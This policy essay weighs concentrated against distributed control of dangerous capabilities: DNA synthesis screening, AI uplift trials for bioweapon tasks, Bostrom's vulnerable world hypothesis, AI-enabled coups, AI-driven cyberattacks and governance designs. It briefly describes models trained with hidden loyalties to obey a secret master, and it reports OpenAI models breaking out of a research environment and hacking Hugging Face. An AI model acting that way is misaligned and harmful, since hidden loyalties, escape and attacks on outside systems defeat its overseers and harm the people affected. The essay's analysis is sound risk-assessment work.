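The November policy tries to restore central control over DNA synthesis by building it into the machine. A new synthesizer sold to a federally funded laboratory must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. The buyer will own the machine, but its access to the machine's main function can be revoked. Machines already in laboratories are harder to deal with. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the journal *Science*'s coverage, reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins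 or buy back older machines but does not require them to.

Community laboratories give amateurs access to equipment they could not afford alone. Genspace, which opened in Brooklyn in 2010, was one of the first. These laboratories generally work with low-risk organisms under safety rules they set themselves. Their members buy DNA from the same companies as everyone else, so the laboratories spread skills more than they reduce dependence on suppliers. They may also improve safety, because newcomers work beside experienced people who can watch them.

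Automated contract laboratories, also called cloud laboratories, use robots to carry out instructions that customers send over the internet. A small company can run experiments this way without owning equipment or hiring technicians, just as Instagram grew on rented servers. The laboratory gains the same kind of power as a cloud company because it can see each experiment and refuse to perform it. IFP recommends treating these laboratories as control points as well.

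AI design tools that run on the user's own computer have no such hub. In 2025, researchers used an AI model trained on genomes to design working viruses that infect only bacteria, some different enough from known viruses to count as new species. Such viruses could become treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure. But software that looks only for close matches to known dangers may not recognise a new design, so developers are building tools that predict what a sequence would do. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has shown that a design tool can put a hidden watermark in a protein without impairing its function. The watermark could help a supplier trace a design to the tool that made it, if the tool's developer had adopted the system.

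### Tacit knowledge in past weapons programmes

Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. A recipe may tell a cook to knead dough until it feels right, and she learns what that means through failed attempts. Biologists have similar trouble with living cells, which may behave differently when the water, equipment or person handling them changes.

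For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an American scholar of weapons proliferation, interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists and compared their programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She concluded that money, documents and materials were not enough to develop bioweapons. Success also depended on teams that stayed together for years and on managers who let specialists learn from one another.

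In the 1980s the Soviet Union moved production of one weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan. Despite detailed written instructions, the plant took years to succeed and needed experienced staff from the sites that had developed the weapon. Iraq had state resources and scientists trained abroad, but had produced only crude weapons by the Gulf War of 1991. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and university-educated members, but its biological attacks caused no known injuries. The cult turned to chemical weapons and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

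Secrecy made these problems worse. A group working in secret cannot openly recruit specialists or ask outsiders why an experiment failed, and its leaders may keep members apart so that no one can betray the whole project. Better equipment would remove only some of these obstacles, because they come from the group's situation as much as from biology.

Five programmes are a small sample. Most predate cheap DNA, all predate modern AI, and any successful programmes that remained secret would be missing from it. The more serious objection is that commercial biology keeps turning skills into products. A biologist who orders a gene doesn't need to know how to make one, and a customer of an automated laboratory may never use a pipette. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that each new tool requires new skills. That reply was strong when only other specialists could teach those skills, but an AI model can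 now answer a beginner's questions.

### Controlled trials of AI help

The largest laboratory test of whether AI can replace such teaching ran in 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half access to AI models as well as the internet. The rest had only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks attempting tasks of the kind involved in building a virus.

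Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The participants with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, according to IFP, whose authors belong to an organisation that helped fund the study. That result would be very unlikely by chance if the tasks were independent. But the same people attempted many of the tasks, so if one group happened to have slightly more able members, they could have raised its scores on several of them. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

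AI has made a much larger difference in tests that involve no laboratory work. In 2025 Anthropic had experts grade written plans for a task related to biological weapons. People using its Claude Opus 4 model averaged 63 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for those with only the internet, though each group was small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as those without it. The beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

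Together the trials suggest that the models of 2025 gave beginners much more help with knowing what to do than with doing it. This is consistent with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's findings, but it is weak evidence about late 2026, because models have improved a great deal since the laboratory trial. The IFP guide says that trial will probably be the last of its kind to find no substantial effect. Automated laboratories could also make a beginner's clumsiness less important, which would make the laboratories' checks on customers more important.

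### Shipping, copying and recall

Biology differs from the internet on several of the features used to compare technologies, especially the cost of copying and the need for continued supply. A file can cross the world in a second, but suppliers have to post DNA to a real address, which gives them time to check the order and gives governments a shipment to trace.

Once an organism exists, however, it may copy itself without any supplier, which is often useful. A laboratory can share a harmless strain of yeast with a hundred others, and each can grow as much as it needs. Bacteria have produced insulin for people with diabetes since the early 1980s. But a dangerous organism, once released, can also spread without further help from whoever made it.

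Nobody can recall a pathogen or an open-weight model once it has been released, but a copy of a model does nothing until someone runs it. The Mirai malware, like a pathogen, spread by itself, but its victims could restart or replace an infected camera. Software companies can also fix a weakness by sending users an update. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a vaccine, which somebody has to test, manufacture, transport and give to each person, and which people may refuse.

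### Whether defence can keep up

This difference underlies Dario Amodei's main worry about open-weight models and biology. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he suggested that sufficiently capable models might quickly give attackers a pandemic-level weapon, while defence would remain "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, biology has a bad offence-defence balance, meaning that attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. It would then resemble the easily available destructive technology in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for stronger control.

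The claim about attack is a forecast. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and the laboratory trial did not show that AI had made beginners competent. But a rare event can be catastrophic, so the lack of past cases is only limited reassurance if the necessary skills are becoming easier to acquire.

There is better evidence for the claim about defence. A Covid-19 vaccine entered human trials about two months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and several countries had authorized vaccines by the end of the year. But poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Designing the vaccine was the fastest part, so AI that speeds up design will save little time unless testing, manufacturing and delivery also become faster.

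However, some defences can be ready before an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) plans for detection, attribution and resilience as well as prevention, and *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's uses in defence deserve at least as much attention as its dangers. Detection has gained the most from cheap sequencing. A city can search its wastewater for genetic material that is spreading unusually fast, without knowing in advance what to look for. If each infected person infects three others, a city that notices an outbreak two rounds of infection earlier faces about a ninth as many new cases.

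Clean air could slow an outbreak before anyone has identified the cause. Ventilation, filters and certain kinds of ultraviolet light remove or disable many airborne germs, including ones nobody has seen before. If each person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round. If cleaner air halved the number each person infects, the tenth round would have about 58. The outbreak would still grow, but vaccine makers would have much more time. The assumed halving is the weak point of this calculation, because people also infect each other at home and at close range, where a building's ventilation helps less.

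Amodei's argument is therefore strong against defences that begin after an attack but weaker against those already in place. Few cities or buildings have defences of the second kind at the necessary scale. An owner who pays for clean air also protects many people who contribute nothing, and the same problem discourages DNA suppliers from screening. IFP accordingly presents screening as an interim measure while governments build better defences. Unlike screening, air filters protect people without requiring anyone to inspect scientists' orders or decide who may do research.

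## Whether dangerous capabilities are safer in few hands or many

Some dangerous capabilities may have no defence as unobtrusive as cleaning the air is against airborne disease, so somebody has to decide who may use them. One view is that fewer users are safer, because any large group will include someone willing to cause a disaster. The opposing view is that the few who keep the capability could use it to dominate everyone else.

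### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

His main example is an imagined world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined world, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could close physics departments and confiscate batteries, but the secret would eventually leak, and glass would still be easy to get.

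Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone abhors, and countries cannot reliably solve global problems together when their vital security interests are involved. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

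For a cheap weapon, the argument has these steps:

1. If research continues, someone will eventually discover an easy way to cause mass destruction.
2. Among the many people able to use it, a few will want to.
3. Governments cannot watch and intercept people well enough to stop all of them.
4. No affordable defence will be ready in time.
5. Devastation is therefore extremely likely unless prevention and global governance become much stronger.

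The risk that a weapon will be used depends heavily on how many people have it. If N people have it and each has a chance p of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, that chance is 63 per cent a year with a million people and 0.1 per cent with a thousand. The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to use the weapon and decides independently. But real attackers copy one another, and a thousand carefully chosen people would probably be less dangerous than a thousand random ones.

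The damage from each use matters too. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who work for a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb. Most cities might survive if this were possible. But if the same effort could produce a sufficiently deadly pathogen, a single release could kill billions.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Humanity's survival so far offers limited reassurance, since nobody could have written a history of a world where a technology had already destroyed civilization.

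He also describes dangers that remain even when only a few owners have a weapon. During the Cold War, each superpower kept missiles on submarines that the other could not find, so neither could attack without expecting retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, whichever side struck first might have escaped largely unharmed, so each of the two governments would have had a reason to strike before the other did. The hypothesis therefore supports stronger cooperation between governments as well as stronger policing of individuals.

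Bostrom thinks humanity would need to police the whole world through real-time surveillance to be generally able to survive weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make. Whoever ran that system would have a far greater ability to watch others (the "panopticon effect") than any internet company or intelligence agency has today.

### Rulers who no longer need cooperation

In April 1961, French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle broadcast an order to soldiers not to obey the generals. Conscripts heard it on their transistor radios and many refused to cooperate with the coup, which collapsed within days.

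Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a British research organisation, argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this kind of check:

1. Seizing or keeping power over a country has always required many people's cooperation.
2. Some of those people may refuse, which stops some attempts and discourages others.
3. AI systems could eventually do enough of their work, and could be loyal to whoever controls them.
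4. A few people may control the most capable systems.
5. A small group could therefore seize power more easily than before.

The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) covers three ways an AI-enabled coup could happen. Plotters could turn a country's existing armed forces against its government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the institutions that limit his power. Secret loyalties would make any of these harder to detect. For instance, a developer might train a military system to work normally for years but obey a hidden master during a crisis.

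The owner of an internet hub can watch people or cut them off, but AI could also supply its owner with a workforce. When Iran cut its connections to the outside internet in 2019, it still needed police and soldiers to deal with the protesters. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees for a country of 16 million people, or one for every 180 residents. An AI system that read everyone's messages would need far fewer employees.

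In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs distinguish two groups whose cooperation leaders could stop needing. The first group can remove a leader, and includes generals, intelligence chiefs, senior officials and company directors. The second is ordinary people, who have influence because others need them to work, spend and serve in the army. A strike, for example, is effective only if the employer loses something when workers stay home. Stead and Hobbs reserve the term "extreme concentration" for cases where a small group severely disempowers most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

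However, rulers' need for cooperation has not reliably protected people from dictatorship. North Korea's government has ruled for more than 75 years through human soldiers and officials. A government that comes to need its citizens less also does not necessarily become a dictatorship. Many governments that rely on oil revenue rather than taxes are authoritarian, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change if they are already in place. Norway is only a partial guide to AI, because its government still relies on human police officers, soldiers and civil servants.

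The three routes also depend on different technologies. Armies still need people for most physical work, so a private robot army seems further away than an elected leader using AI to find opponents, draft orders and replace reluctant officials. The leader's tasks are mostly office work, which AI already does well.

A small group is less reassuring than the earlier calculation suggests once motives are considered. Bostrom observes that only someone with very unusual values would blow up a city, whereas money and status appeal to nearly everybody. A given person may therefore be much more likely to misuse a capability to seize power than to destroy a city. If ten leaders each had an independent 1 per cent chance of trying to seize power in a given year, the chance that at least one would try is about 10 per cent. But ten leaders might stop one another, which is a reason to prefer them to a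 single leader.

Davidson and his colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities. They do not conclude that everyone should have the most capable models. Their recommendations would divide control among a limited number of parties, so they would do little to increase the number of people who could make a dangerous weapon.

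### Attack and defence as investment grows

Bostrom's argument depends on defence failing to keep up with attack. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), argued that whether defence keeps up can change as both sides invest more. In several of their examples, more investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. A small army cannot cover a long border, so an invader of similar size can find a gap. If both armies become large enough, the defenders can cover the whole border.

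Software can behave in the same way. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have probability p of finding any particular one. Defenders repair what they find, so attackers need a flaw that the defenders have missed. The chance that they have at least one is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))²⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers have a usable flaw |
|---|---|
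| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Better tools for everyone therefore make this program less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that. The transition could be very damaging. Giving defenders the tools early would help. If defenders found 99 per cent of the flaws while attackers still found 50 per cent, the attackers' chance of finding a flaw that defenders had missed would be about 10 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent when both sides find half.

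The example assumes that defenders repair flaws at once and add no new ones. But attackers may be able to use a published repair to attack users who have not yet installed it, as happened with Firefox, and programmers constantly write new code. Defence is harder still in biology, because protecting people from a new pathogen takes much longer than repairing a program. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that an early advantage for attackers need not last, but they do not show that every technology will reach the stage where defence wins.

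### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). According to Martin (*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026), the attackers used programs that direct AI agents to search for weaknesses and break in. Security professionals had designed these programs to test their clients' defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

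The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that they exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect.

This is evidence against the idea that cheap attacks must overwhelm defenders. The evidence is limited, though, because preventable attacks still do damage when organisations have not prepared for them. The NCSC may also have missed quieter attackers. David Chismon, who co-wrote the report, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, since automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

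The attacks are not clear evidence for restricting open-weight models either. The NCSC attributed the low cost to open models or to the illegal resale of access to company-run models. Developers can close resellers' accounts, but keeping the weights private had not stopped attackers from using the models.

On 1 December the NCSC issued a more worrying assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours.

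In an earlier forecast covering the years to 2027, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would soon get AI's full benefit in advanced attacks, while most other groups adapted commercial and open models. The autumn attacks fit that forecast well. But if open models remain six or seven months behind in computer security, ordinary attackers could have a model as capable as the two December models by mid-2027. Defenders have until then to fix the weaknesses such a model would find.

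### Estimates from 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks, including power centralization. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

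For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something such as democracy. They did this once assuming that nobody took further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

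| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures (95% interval) | With practical measures | Experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |

The intervals overlap too much to establish which risk is greater. The categories also fit the two arguments poorly. The weapons and cyberattacks category included the weapons programmes of powerful states as well as lone attackers, and the power centralization category included unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A $100 billion loss is far easier to reach than a lasting dictatorship, so the 18 per cent figure is not an estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup.

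The percentages may also be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People worried about AI may also have been more willing to take part. The survey didn't define the practical measures, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another wider access. The study is better evidence that specialists take both dangers seriously than that either policy would reduce them.

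### Baker's choice between two extremes

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker accused Dario Amodei of wanting only Anthropic and the American government to decide who could use very powerful AI. Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

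Amodei described the debate as a false choice between distributing AI widely and using regulation to concentrate it among a few companies and politicians. Baker's side assumes that large companies will capture any regulator and use the rules to exclude competitors, and that AI will spread widely if governments leave it alone.

AI can become concentrated without any regulation because computing power is expensive, and regulation need not favour the largest companies, since rules can apply mainly to them. Amodei favours testing the leading models more rigorously than those behind them, which would slow the leaders and help their challengers. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though large chains find it easier to comply. The undated essay *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* rejects the choice between unrestricted open weights and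 trust in a few private laboratories, and calls for more open science.

Baker's dilemma also treats control and capability as the same thing. American telephone customers could say what they liked over AT&T's monopoly network, and a biologist can order almost any gene from a supplier that screens her order. In both cases many people have the capability while a central body keeps limited control.

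His worry about regulators is still reasonable, because an agency that can stop a dangerous model can also stop one for political reasons. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that queues for approval would hold back American companies while Chinese companies carried on. He considers advanced AI "too powerful to centralize". Dean Ball, a policy writer, told Interconnects that open-weight models are an insurance policy in the coming fight with governments over AI. A middle position therefore needs some protection against whoever runs the central check.

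### Favouring defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people speed up the development of technologies that protect more than they threaten. He calls this d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive or decentralized and acc for acceleration. Air filters, vaccines, secure software and encrypted messaging are examples. An air filter makes a household safer from pathogens without giving the filter's maker power over the household.

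The hardest problem for d/acc is that defences must stop every weapon, while an attacker needs only one that gets through. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that one cheap, sufficiently destructive technology would defeat the strategy. Preparing for two pandemics at once costs far more than starting a second one, and a country with excellent missile defences could still lose a city to a bomb in a shipping container.

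The objection succeeds if such a weapon exists and many people can make it. But nobody knows whether one will exist, and better defences would reduce the number of technologies that need strict control in the meantime. Buterin himself thinks defence may not be enough against the most advanced AI. In a 2025 follow-up, he suggested that industrial AI chips could require weekly signatures from several international bodies. In an emergency, these bodies could withhold their signatures and stop most of the world's AI computing for a year or two. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so nobody could use them to shut down only one company or country.

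One commenter on the forum post rejects the aim of controlling cheap weapons, arguing that firearms made democracy possible because a peasant could kill a knight, and that people will need similar threats against future rulers. Orwell made a related argument about rifles. But a rifle kills a few people at a time, and its owner can threaten without firing. If millions of people could each start a pandemic, some would do it without making any demands.

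### Central checks with wide use

Another possibility is to let almost everyone use AI while a central body removes or monitors its most dangerous abilities. The forum post gives the example of a medical system that designs new drugs for anyone but cannot comply with a request for a biological weapon. Amodei's proposed safety tests are a milder version of this approach. He also likes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body similar to FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

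Tests can give defenders time. A developer that finds its model unusually good at hacking can first offer it to the people who maintain important software, as in the earlier example where the attackers' chance fell to about 10 per cent. But whoever chooses those people may favour friends or allies.

The main weakness of central checks is the discretion they give to the people who run them. In June 2026, American officials made Anthropic withdraw two models for everyone without having published any rules for such orders. Companies can overreach too, as Konwinski argued Anthropic did with its short-lived policy against suspected competitors.

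The forum post accepts much more concentration than Amodei does. It expects the American and Chinese governments to take over the leading laboratories and permanently deny dangerous AI to everyone else. It suggests that most people might still live well, because AI could make goods so cheap that even slight concern for others among the rulers would be enough to keep everyone comfortable. The reply objects that many people also enjoy having power over others, and that comfort will not last if people cannot defend it. The reply's argument is stronger because it assumes only that some rulers will behave as many past rulers have.

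Published rules, appeals to independent courts and several competing testers would make abuse harder. They would also make the check slower.

### One project under divided authority

Governments could instead combine the most dangerous AI work in one international project and divide authority over it. Competing laboratories would no longer have a reason to rush, and no government or company could direct the project alone.

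*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for an American government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), without endorsing one. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. Auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Leaders and technical staff could each order an emergency pause. Employees who objected to a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case.

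An international project could use the same features, with board members from several countries. Suppose an order needs approval from five members, and each would wrongly approve a dangerous order one time in ten. If they decided independently, all five would approve it one time in 100,000. But if they all relied on misleading advice from the same AI system, their five votes would give little more protection than one. The safeguards also depend on employees who can notice a problem and refuse to continue, and AI could replace those employees.

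Rival governments would first have to agree to the project. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. Today's leading AI powers would face a similar problem in deciding who gave up their programmes first.

If only one project existed and a faction captured it, no comparable rival could oppose the faction. The project would also still be exposed to accidents. The programmer antirez expects the first serious AI incident to come from a failed test or an employee's mistake inside a leading laboratory rather than from an open-weight model. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face. The company then paused some of its training for two weeks. Dividing authority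 over a laboratory would not by itself have contained those models, but a board with no competitors to worry about might have found it easier to order a longer pause.
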